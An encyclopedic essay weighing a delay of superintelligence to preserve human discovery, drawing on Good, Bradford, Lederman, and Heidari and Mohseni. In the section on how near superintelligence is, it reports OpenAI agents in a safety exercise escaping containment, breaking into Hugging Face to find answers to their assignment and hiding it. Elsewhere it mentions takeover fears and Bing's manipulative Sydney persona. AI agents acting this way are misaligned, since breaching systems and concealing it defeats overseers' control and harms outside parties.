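# Whether to delay artificial superintelligence so that people go on leading discovery and invention

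## What superintelligence is and what delaying it would mean

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, but several leading AI companies are trying to, and a growing number of scientists, legislators and members of the public want to stop or postpone the attempt. Most of them fear that people would lose control of such a machine. A separate, less familiar argument concerns human-led innovation, meaning discovery, invention and cultural work in which people choose the questions, do the decisive work or at least understand the result. A machine far better than people at this work might end human-led innovation, and people who object to that would want a delay even if engineers had solved every safety problem. Their opponents reply that the same machine would find cures and prove theorems much sooner, so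 a delay would hold back knowledge and let people die who could have been saved.

### Where the line falls

Human-level general AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across most intellectual work without far exceeding them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places the human level at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. It defines a superintelligence as a system that could outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because experts with unlimited tools could match any machine by building a superintelligence themselves. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each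 is superhuman in only one domain.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test that bears directly on human discovery. Under this test, a machine is superintelligent if it does just as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping. They preferred the other definition, partly because people would still have to use the machine to get results they find worthwhile. That is true, but it may not comfort a scientist much, because wanting an answer is a much smaller job than finding one.

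The phrase "human-level" also has no fixed reference point, according to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect machines to acquire skills in the same proportions as people do. A machine could far surpass every mathematician while still planning less well than a competent plumber, and it would affect mathematicians long before anyone could call it superintelligent.

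Anyone who drafts a ban still has to define superintelligence, and one word can greatly change what the ban covers. In early September 2026, the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar summarized their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. This wording includes human-level general AI as well as AI that surpasses people. The bill they introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This is still a low bar compared with DeepMind's, since a machine slightly better than people at most things would meet it.

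*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a limit below superintelligence, halting development before anyone builds human-level AI that can automate AI research. They expect that such a system could produce a much stronger one within months or a few years, which would leave little time to enforce a higher limit.

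### The last invention

That expectation goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. (The implicit reason is that people managed to design the first one, and a better designer should manage something better.)
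4. The better machine is a better designer in its turn, and the process repeats. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The repetition in the fourth step is the easiest part to doubt, because each machine may be harder to improve than the one before. Genewein and colleagues note that progress would be slow if steady gains in ability require exponentially growing amounts of computing power. Runaway growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows at what point it would start to flatten for AI that does AI research.

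But the conclusion about invention hardly depends on an intelligence explosion. A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity by definition surpasses everyone at inventing. The explosion would only widen the gap and bring it about sooner. Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion must therefore do more than show that self-improvement would stall. They have to doubt that anybody can build the first such machine, or ask what exactly follows from its existence.

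Good's word "need" leaves open the possibility that people could still invent and would go on doing so. Someone who hopes for quick cures can read the sentence as a promise of relief from a burden, but for someone who values human discovery it is closer to a loss, because work that nobody needs may no longer have much point.

Good began the abstract of the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. The proviso about docility therefore matters a great deal, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge attacked it in *Technological Singularity*. He argued that a machine of this kind would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also quoted Good's forecast that someone would more probably than not build the machine within the twentieth century. The forecast failed, which is a reason to distrust dates in this field but doesn't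 affect the logic of the argument.

### Five parts of discovery

"Invention" in Good's sentence covers several jobs. In any discovery, somebody chooses the question, finds an answer, checks it, understands it and decides what to do with it. A machine may take over some of these jobs but not others.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes an early case. Programmers had set computers to prove elementary theorems, including the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. For a triangle AOB with OA equal to OB, the proof compares the triangle with its mirror image, BOA. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle between them is the same, so the two triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Good counted this among the proofs that were better than anything the programmers would have thought of. The computer found the proof, but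 people had chosen the theorem, and anyone who can follow three equalities can check the proof and see why it works.

The division looks different in 2026 because AI systems prove open conjectures, often writing the proofs in a form that lets a computer program check every step. In those cases, machines do both the finding and the checking, and a mathematician can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Understanding a result means being able to explain, check and use it. It differs from the other four items because nobody can do it for someone else, and even when a machine explains a result, a person has to follow the explanation to understand it.

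People cannot count on always being the ones who choose the questions, either. Good's 1962 notes mention a suggestion that a "problem-putting machine" might be more economical than one that solves problems. A rule can require human direction, at least in one field. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the British campaign group ControlAI, would forbid certain automated research on AI itself. Under the draft, an AI system works with "material autonomy" if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each stage. A laboratory where machines made all the discoveries would fall outside that definition if a person really did approve every stage in advance.

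Displacement is the loss of people's role in discovery because machines do the work first or better, and it comes in degrees. A biologist who picks a protein, uses AlphaFold to predict its shape and then works out what the shape means has given up one part of the job. If a machine chose the question and answered it, and the biologist only heard the result, nearly all of the job would be gone.

### Slowing, pausing and banning

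Delay means any deliberate postponement of superintelligence, and the proposals differ mainly in how the delay ends. A slowdown lets development continue at a lower speed. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said he is "absolutely in favor of trying" this if other countries slow down too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A pause temporarily stops some or all advanced development. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for a pause of at least six months, according to the same announcement.

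A conditional prohibition lasts until stated conditions are met, not until a fixed date. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, those conditions are broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. A permanent ban has no built-in end, although a later legislature could repeal it. One proposal can combine several of these. Stan reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and also pause work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations until a new federal department has staff and rules in place.

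The kind of delay that makes sense depends on the reason for wanting it. Six months may be enough to finish some safety tests, but would do very little for someone who fears the end of human discovery. A ban that ends once superintelligence is safe would end just when that person's fear comes true. An advocate of human-led innovation therefore needs a ban with a different condition for ending it, or no such condition at all.

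### Two reasons for delay

The safety reason is that people might lose control of a superintelligence and that everyone could die as a result. Most of the proposals are based on this reason. Scher and colleagues say they propose a halt mainly because of misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and the prospect of AI taking over. They add that people who don't share those fears may support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment and misuse. The displacement reason is that people would lose their part in discovery.

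A scene in Good's 1962 essay separates the two. Good imagines machines working on the hardest problems of science, and would prefer a single oracle controlled by the United Nations. Medicine makes "giant strides every month", and "human scientists might have to take a back seat". Suppose that this oracle is perfectly safe. It never deceives anyone, it stops when told to, and its cures work. Safety is then no longer a reason for delay, but every scientist on earth still comes second to the oracle on every problem.

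A machine could instead be hostile and brilliant at hacking and manipulation, but no better at chemistry or mathematics than an average student. It would not take over scientists' work, but it might kill them, so the safety reason for delay would apply in full. This machine is too narrow to be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense, but some proposed bans would cover it. ControlAI defines superintelligence by its power to do serious damage to national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A machine that could do no such damage would fall outside the definition even if it did the work of every chemist in Britain.

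Anyone who wants people to go on making discoveries has a reason to care about safety, because human extinction would end human discovery. But a person who cares only about safety has no similar reason to care who makes the discoveries.

### How near it is

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has moved Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and that it has found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Agents have also done things nobody asked for. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during a safety exercise, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped containment, broke into the company Hugging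 Face to look for answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level general AI.

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is even possible. Newport says that many key innovations are missing and that larger language models (the systems behind chatbots) will not supply them, but the brief essay does not say which innovations these are. It dismisses the idea that models will close the gap by programming better versions of themselves as a trope from the 1960s, linking to Good's paper. Some later evidence counts against that dismissal. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems,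 reported that models inside Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI agents that help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and faster progress at one laboratory is still far from an intelligence explosion. Despite doubting that superintelligence is achievable, Newport wants intervention against the leading laboratories because he thinks their pursuit of it makes them reckless now.

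If Newport is right, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something that nobody can make, and human discovery would still be at risk from cheaper copies of present AI systems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under a thousand in ten, even if the best systems became no more capable.

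## The case for delay from the value of human achievement

The argument that human discovery deserves protection for its own sake has four steps:

1. Making discoveries is part of a good life and a good civilisation.
2. Discovery has this value only if people do it themselves, and only if the result is needed or they are the first to reach it.
3. A superintelligence would find everything sooner and better, so people's own discoveries would be neither needed nor first.
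4. So there is a reason to delay building one.

This argument is easier to find in pieces than whole. The philosopher Gwen Bradford worked out what achievement is and why it has value, but did not set out to argue about AI. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman (2025) states most of the argument and then rejects it.

### Why difficulty has value

In ordinary speech, an achievement is a valuable result that someone brings about through their own difficult and competent effort. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, keeps the difficulty and the competence but doesn't require a valuable result, since being on top of a mountain isn't valuable in itself. Climbing the mountain is an achievement because it is hard, whereas nobody would say the same of reaching the summit by helicopter. Difficulty also depends on the person, so tying a pair of shoelaces can be an achievement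 for a man with one arm. Hard work alone is not enough, because someone who has no idea what they are doing deserves no credit if their work happens to succeed. But an achievement can still depend partly on luck, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as one even though it owed much to chance.

Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty can be valuable even though people generally avoid it. Perfectionism, a theory with roots in Aristotle, holds that a good human life consists in exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Reason is the usual example, and Bradford adds the will. Difficult work exercises the will and competent work exercises reason, so an achievement has value even if nothing useful comes of it. As evidence, she points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, presumably because they find the work itself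 worthwhile.

Few human activities are as difficult as scientific discovery or take as much competence. If perfectionism is right, discovery therefore belongs in a good life, at least for those who can do it. Sukaina Hirji, in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, objects that Bradford's theory rests too narrowly on effort and the will. A mathematician who sees a proof immediately, without straining, has surely achieved something. But this dispute hardly affects the case for delay, because whether the value comes from effort or from insight, it comes from something the mathematician does and would no longer do if a machine did it.

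The claim about civilisation has less support, mostly the testimony of people who do the work. The mathematician Vladimir Lazić (2026) argues against giving up activities, such as art, that our species has pursued for thousands of years. An activity's age is a weak reason by itself to keep it, because people also ground grain by hand for thousands of years. Lederman gives a better reason, which is that he understands enough of the leading work to feel part of a joint effort, even though he considers his own work a backwater of human thought. If many people feel this way, a discovery is worth something to far more people than its discoverer.

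### One drug, found twice

Suppose a chemist spends six years looking for a drug against a parasite. She makes four hundred compounds. Most do nothing, some poison the mice, and a few work but break down in the liver within minutes. From the failures she works out which part of the molecule the liver breaks down, changes it, and gets a compound that cures the infection. This is an achievement in Bradford's sense because the work was hard and the chemist's competence explains why it succeeded.

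If the same chemist had a superintelligence, she could type a description of the parasite, ask for a drug, and an hour later have the same molecule, with instructions for making it. The same patients would recover. But typing the request would be easy, and her knowledge of chemistry would have almost nothing to do with the answer. Bradford's book, as quoted in Epoché Magazine, holds that an achiever must have "the right sort of understanding about the final product". The chemist may learn later why the molecule works, but she would not need to know that to get the drug, so getting it would not be an achievement by Bradford's standard.

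The chemist differs from the lottery winner in *the intrinsic value of achievements* (2017), a summary of Bradford's theory by the philosopher John Danaher. The lottery winner brings about a very unlikely result by pure luck. The chemist can rely on the machine, but the competence behind the drug isn't hers.

Danaher and another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, call this kind of loss an achievement gap. Writing about work, they judge an achievement by four things: the value of the output, how much the person contributed other than by luck, how much effort and dedication they put in, and how freely they took it on. The chemist asks the machine as freely as she once ran experiments, but she does worse on the other three. The drug is as valuable as ever, but she produced only a paragraph of text. Her contribution shrinks from six years of experiments to one request, and her effort from six years of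 work to an hour.

Danaher and Nyholm make an exception for people who direct machines' work. If the chemist picked a parasite that everyone else had ignored, the choice may be an achievement even though the chemistry is not. They think people deserve less of even this credit when a machine works out its own methods. AlphaGo's programmers built and supervised it, but they were not responsible for its winning moves.

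Lucas Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, finds two claims mixed together here: that automation may open up achievement gaps, and the much stronger claim that it may reduce the possibilities for meaningful achievement on balance. Only the stronger claim helps the case for delay, because a chemist who loses one kind of achievement can often move to another. She might have the AI of 2026 screen compounds against a parasite while she studies the parasite's biology, but a superintelligence would by definition be better at the biology too.

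### Needed or first

Bradford's theory supports only half of the second premise. It requires people to do the work themselves, but it doesn't require them to be first or the result to be needed. If the chemist ignored the machine and found the drug on her own, she would achieve as much as if the machine didn't exist, just as climbing Everest is still an achievement long after Hillary and Tenzing. An advocate of delay therefore has to show that being needed or being first also matters.

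Lederman, who teaches philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin, published his essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. It uses polar exploration to argue that being first matters. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole by ski and dogsled in December 1911. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, hauling his sleds by hand after the motorized ones had failed, and found Amundsen's flag. By 1926 Amundsen was flying over the North Pole in an airship, and the age of skis and dogs was over. Lederman suspects that the age of people exploring ideas is also ending. Worthwhile discoveries are scarce, and "A territory, once seen, can't be seen first again." If machines make all the remaining discoveries, nobody can lead a life of discovery any more. If discovery is valuable in its own right, that loss may be irreparable.

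Lederman would partly like this argument to be true, but he has come to think it isn't. He imagines that an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think Fleming's life was any worse for it, he says, because Fleming relieved great suffering on Earth and the alien did not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, whether that is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

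The example is evidence against the importance of being first, but not against the importance of being needed. The alien's penicillin never reached London, so Fleming's patients still depended on him. If the alien had been in the next laboratory, giving penicillin to anyone who asked, patients would not have needed Fleming's research, and it would seem more like a hobby. A superintelligence, unlike the alien, would be on the same planet as the patients.

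A better rival could spoil an achievement in another way. In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Ian Dunkle (2019) argues that an achievement is difficult if others would have to work hard to compete, however hard or easy the achiever found it. A virtuoso's effortless performance can therefore count as an achievement. But the chemist's six years of work are impressive only as long as her rivals would need years too. If a machine that needs an hour counts as a rival, her discovery loses its difficulty and therefore its value, even if she never uses the machine.

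Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's program, retired because there was now an opponent that nobody could beat, so he evidently counted machines as competitors. But Lederman points out that the Greeks ran races at the Olympics long after they had domesticated the horse. The comparison works better for sport than for science, because spectators come to watch a person run, while hardly anyone funds chemistry for the sake of watching chemists work.

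### What would be left to find

The third premise is nearly true by definition, since discovery consists largely of intellectual tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that there is no principled reason why AI could not surpass the best human minds in insight and creativity. Human brains evolved for survival rather than science, whereas developers could optimize an AI for research alone. Such an AI could work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

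According to *Math after AI* (2026), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems and building theories is "bound to be disappointed". Some people hope that humans will go on doing this work while machines solve the problems.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) leaves people more to do. They would set social objectives, supply historical and embodied understanding, weigh consequences, help with interpretation and govern the machines. These are serious jobs, but they don't include discovery, so anyone who accepts this division of labour accepts most of the third premise. In *Implications of Automating Science*, Makoto Kureha (2023) describes a Ted Chiang short story that imagines something similar, in which beings far more intelligent than humans do all the original research. Most human scientists have quit,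 and the rest practise "hermeneutics", trying to make sense of results they could not have produced. Whether that would be enough depends on how much understanding is worth without discovery. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats human understanding as an indispensable aim of science.

### From a loss to a delay

Even if people would lose something valuable, they could respond in ways other than delay. Danaher and Nyholm suggest paying more attention to other good features of work, such as autonomy and colleagues. They also suggest leaving some finishing touches to people, treating achievement as belonging to teams, and looking for it outside the workplace. Danaher, whom Lederman quotes, even wants to "hasten the obsolescence of humans in the arena of work", because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time.

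These remedies work only if something worth achieving remains elsewhere, which is doubtful for anyone who cares about discovery in particular. If there is only so much to discover, that person has a direct reason to wait, because people will make some of the discoveries in each year without a superintelligence, and those will still be theirs after one is built. A short delay would therefore add to what people achieve, but only by a few years' worth of discoveries.

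A practice may also be hard to restart once it has stopped. Mathematicians learn research by doing it, usually beginning with problems of modest size. In August 2026, Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. One of the results was a lower bound on the number of steps needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. A reader named Robert commented that the proof used a known method and taught the field no new ideas, but would have been a great training opportunity for a student. If machines solve every problem of that size, there may soon be nobody who can attempt the larger ones, even if people later want to.

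Aaronson goes on to ask whether he would want the largest problems solved at all. The best-known problem in his field is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He asks whether he would want the answer "if the price were to destroy those human practices forever", but doesn't say.

Aaronson had recently been teaching theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds at a summer camp, with paper, pencils and protractors. He describes the camp as an act of "conscious defiance", since AI can already do nearly all of its puzzles better than any human. The children know this and call out answers anyway, which suggests that people could go on learning mathematics even if AI surpassed them at all of it. But he thinks that human-led mathematical research might have no point by the time these children are adults.

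Lederman responds to much the same prospect with grief. His wife's family comes from Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps whose dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or dried and then seasoned and boiled. Young people there no longer speak the dialects. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for this, but the young don't wish that anyone had forced more people to stay, and the old, who remember not being sure of a meal, don't want to go back fifty years. He expects that a world where people's work is no longer needed will likewise be better overall, and he does not call for a delay.

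The comparison leaves out who decides. Each family in Val Camonica chose, for its own reasons, to move away or to buy its chestnuts in a shop, but a few companies could bring superintelligence to everyone at once, including people who would rather have kept their work. Someone could agree with Lederman that the new world would be better and still want a delay, so that the people who stand to lose from superintelligence have some say in when it arrives.

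### Losing a culture without noticing

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the worry from science to culture in *Position* (2025), a paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through a series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. Culture has tended to serve people partly because it could not spread without them. A song that nobody wanted to sing died out, and a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems make and pass on much of a culture, ideas can spread without appealing to people or doing them any good. They can also change faster than a society can learn to resist the harmful ones.

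Subramanyam Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, divides this displacement into three changes. Machines produce more of the stories, pictures and music because they can make them cheaply and tailor them to each person. They also select what people see. Finally, they replace other people as the companions, tutors and debating partners who help us work out what to value. Sahoo considers the last change the most profound because it cuts the link between human experience and how culture develops.

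A scientist can tell when a machine has proved a theorem first. Cultural displacement is harder to see, according to Sahoo, because culture shapes what people want, so people who have lost their own culture may be content with its replacement. Lederman expects future generations to know how to live without needed work, but if machines helped form their tastes, their contentment would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

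But the same point applies to people who value discovery now. Lederman suspects that he cares about being first because of how his parents raised him. If upbringing discredits his grandchildren's contentment, it should also discredit his dread, and then neither feeling settles whether anything of value has been lost.

Sahoo's main example is Sydney, an erratic and manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Articles and posts about Sydney were bound to end up in the training data of later models, and researchers found that they could easily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo treats Sydney as a piece of culture that spread through AI training rather than through people. But journalists and users wrote those articles and posts because they found Sydney fascinating, so people did much of the spreading. The case shows how AI output can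 enter the training data of later models, but it is weak evidence that humans have lost control of culture.

The cultural argument also fits a ban on superintelligence poorly. AI could flood the market with cheap novels without outperforming every novelist, so human writers could be widely displaced even under a ban. Sahoo accordingly proposes controls on the use of AI in culture, including citizens' assemblies with binding powers and advance approval for new kinds of application. Kulveit and colleagues present the loss of human influence as an existential risk, so their paper is largely a safety argument. The part relevant to human-led innovation is their narrower claim that people might stop making their own culture and not miss it.

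### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Critics of delay have accused people who fear human extinction of speciesism, arguing that machines might go on to build a civilisation just as valuable as ours. The charge is even more awkward for people who fear displacement, because the discoveries would still happen and they object only to who makes them. Suppose foreign chemists became so good that French chemists never again found a drug first. Few people would think France could justly stop the foreigners from doing chemistry.

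One reply is that the foreign chemists already exist and have careers to lose, whereas a superintelligence does not exist yet, so delay would take nothing from it. Someone who thinks we owe it to possible beings to create them will disagree. French chemists could also join the foreigners' laboratories and learn to keep up, which nobody could do with a superintelligence.

Bradford's theory suggests another reply. A machine that easily finds the drug in an hour has not achieved anything in her sense, because achievement requires difficulty. If machines took over such work, there would be less achievement in the world. But a superintelligence might have hard problems of its own, far beyond ours, and nobody knows whether it would have a will to exercise on them. Perfectionism is also awkward to use here, because it locates the human good in characteristically human capacities, and a critic will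 ask why those capacities deserve special treatment.

The best answer is a more modest claim, that people can want to go on making discoveries without believing that a machine's discoveries are worth less than theirs, much as people in a small country can want their own literature without thinking badly of anyone else's. On this view, human achievement is an interest that counts for something but must be weighed against every other interest, including those of machines, if they turn out to have any.

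### What the patient wants

A parent whose child has the parasite that the chemist's drug treats wants the drug soon and does not care who found it. If a machine can supply it in an hour, the chemist's six years look like an indulgence. Lederman asks "what stranger narcissism could there be" than regretting the end of other people's suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that the value of a product, such as a cure for cancer, does not account for all the value of the achievement behind it. So the parent's indifference doesn't show that the chemist's work was worth nothing apart from the drug. But the parent still has the stronger claim. Bradford accepts that obligations to others often outweigh our reasons to pursue achievement. By that standard, a chemist with a superintelligence at hand should ask it for the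 drug and give up the achievement, because otherwise patients would be ill for six more years so that she could have satisfying work.

The case for delay is stronger for discoveries that no patient is waiting for, such as the exact distance to a remote galaxy or a theorem about infinite sets. Much of the value of such work lies in what it does for the people who carry it out and follow it. If superintelligence could do only mathematics and astronomy, postponing it would do little harm. But a superintelligence is by definition good at nearly everything, so postponing it for the sake of mathematicians would also postpone whatever it could do for sick people, unless a narrower AI could find the drugs they need in the meantime.

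## The case that people must go on understanding and directing science

A parent has good reason to care whether anybody knows how a child's medicine works, even if they may not care who discovered it. If the medicine stops working, or causes a new illness ten years later, somebody will have to find out why. This is a different argument for human-led science, based on what a society needs to understand rather than on what researchers achieve. Hoda Heidari, who works on machine learning, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher of science, both at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in October 2026 in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*.

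### An oracle that gives no reasons

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, a proof of an old conjecture or the shape of a protein that nobody has imaged. It never explains its answers, and people may be unable to work out the explanations themselves. They say that most of us would use the answers, and that we should. But nobody in that world could explain why the vaccine works, or carry on if the oracle were gone.

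*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) describes a similar oracle and holds that scientists would not be satisfied with perfect predictions and would want to know where they came from. Heidari and Mohseni think the rest of society should want to know this too.

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. Many defences of human science depend on something AI still does badly. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), for example, leaves AI to explore possibilities latent in existing knowledge, while people create new conceptual frames and decide which possibilities matter. A superintelligence could by definition create the frames too. Heidari and Mohseni's argument avoids this problem because they already assume that AI is better at science, though they don't assume that it shares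 human values.

### Knowing and understanding

Their principle is that science, whatever else it does, must always aim at "durable, collective human understanding of the world", and that this understanding should serve human ends and values. "Collective" means no single person has to understand everything, as long as people between them do. "Durable" means each generation of researchers teaches the next, since an archive of correct results is useless to people who can't follow them.

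Philosophers of science disagree about whether science progresses by adding to knowledge or to understanding. Alexander Bird argues that it progresses by adding to knowledge, but admits that counting the grains of sand on a beach would contribute very little. Finnur Dellsén (2016), in *Scientific Progress*, argues that science progresses when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world. Grasping includes being able to anticipate what would happen under different circumstances.

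*Understanding scientific progress* (Dellsén 2021) gives the example of an object attached to a spring. Someone pulls the object a distance *x* from its resting position and lets go. The spring exerts a force of −*kx*, where *k* is its stiffness, and force equals mass times acceleration. Without friction, the object's acceleration is therefore −*kx*/*m*. Someone who has merely heard the acceleration from an oracle knows one number, while someone who grasps the formula also knows that doubling the mass would halve the acceleration and that the object's volume makes no difference.

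*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) offers another criterion, that a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Whether they can depends on context and can change over time, so a theory that baffles today's physicists may be intelligible to their students.

Park (2017), in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?*, defends Bird's view that science progresses by increasing knowledge against Dellsén's view that it progresses by increasing understanding. Heidari and Mohseni don't have to settle that dispute, because their argument requires only that understanding be one of science's aims. Scientists' behavior may be a bigger problem for them. *Scientific slop* points out that researchers have cited AlphaFold nearly 50,000 times, and that no ethics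 panel asked whether people should go on predicting protein structures themselves. It concludes that scientists valued the result and not the process. But *Starting at Go* reports that many scientists are uneasy because AlphaFold has revealed no general principles. It compares AlphaFold to Kepler, whose laws predicted the planets' orbits before Newton found the mechanics behind them. Biologists may gladly give up one kind of understanding if doing so leaves them more time to pursue another.

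### Three reasons to want understanding

Heidari and Mohseni first argue that understanding is valuable in itself because a person has to accomplish it and cannot simply be given it. This resembles Bradford's view of achievement, but it doesn't require the person who understands a discovery to have made it. By this standard, a student who finally follows a proof from 1850 has gained something valuable.

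Heidari and Mohseni also give the practical reason that people who understand a technology can foresee and correct its failures, including failures of the AI that produced it. Evans and Duede warn in *After science* that human control of nature is beginning to outpace human understanding of it. The practical reason is largely about safety, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would matter less if somebody solved alignment and could prove it.

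The last reason is self-determination. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest what they don't understand. This reason and the intrinsic one would still apply to Good's docile oracle, so an argument for human-led innovation that doesn't depend on safety has to rest on them.

### Which jobs a machine may do

Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test from the principle. Scientists may hand a task over to AI only if people in their field can still explain, defend and challenge the results without its help, and will keep the skills to do so. Accountable humans must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for people.

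Suppose some doctors want to know whether a drug is safe for small children, and six thousand papers may be relevant. They ask an AI to find the papers and discard the irrelevant ones, which leaves forty. This passes the test because the understanding in such a review lies mainly in putting the findings together, and the doctors can still read the forty papers and argue about them. If they then ask the AI what the forty papers mean and publish its answer as their conclusion, they fail the first part of the test, because they are only repeating what the AI told them, even if it was right. If they also let it decide whether the benefit to the children justifies the risk, they fail the second part.

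Nobody can see whether a researcher thought about the results before asking an AI. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want to test people's understanding in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, and to make a named person responsible for every conclusion. They also want beginners to do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent. In one experiment they cite, people who had AI help while learning a new programming library later understood it less well and were worse at debugging than those who learned without it, and they had not saved much time.

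The way the paper was written shows that its authors' rules allow a great deal of machine work, even in a paper on why people should lead. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. Anthropic's Claude then suggested wording for the two-part test and for the definition of durable collective human understanding, identified four of the main objections, and drafted several passages. The rules allow this provided that the authors can defend every claim themselves.

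### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified when someone has checked it by methods the field accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. They call it understood when people in the field can also explain, defend and contest it. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) likewise counts AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge even though the system is opaque.

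The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued about whether this was a proof or merely showed that the theorem was true. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could follow both the strategy and the program. An AI may produce a proof whose strategy no person understands, and a proof-checking program such as Lean would still certify it.

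Under the proposed rules, a paper that reports an AI's result would state whether any human can explain it, and later work that relies on an unexplained result would say so. Funders would pay people to explain such results, starting with those that would do the most harm if they were wrong. The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, also bases its norms on the value of understanding.

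Heidari and Mohseni call a verified result only "potential" progress until people understand it, and cite Dellsén's 2016 paper in support. But Dellsén revised the account in 2021 to say that science progresses when research makes information publicly available that enables people to understand more, even if nobody has used it yet. An unread proof would then count as progress as long as a mathematician could learn from it.

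### The cost of insisting on understanding

Heidari and Mohseni consider five objections, the most serious of which is that people would die waiting for human-led research if AI could cure a disease years sooner. Their first reply is that their rules govern what scientists record as understood, not what doctors may use. If an AI finds a drug that works in clinical trials, patients can have it immediately while scientists keep trying to explain it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and they still use lithium that way. *Starting at Go* mentions X-rays, which greatly changed medicine long before quantum mechanics could explain them.

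This answers much of the objection, but the examples are less reassuring than they look. Doctors who gave ether in the nineteenth century didn't know how it worked, but they learned what a larger dose would do. Dellsén's definition counts the ability to predict this in varied circumstances as partial understanding. Early X-ray operators burned their hands because they didn't know what the rays did to skin, which they could not have learned from quantum mechanics. A drug labelled "not understood" could be as predictable as ether or could cause unexpected harm, as early X-rays did, so the label should also specify which kind of understanding is missing.

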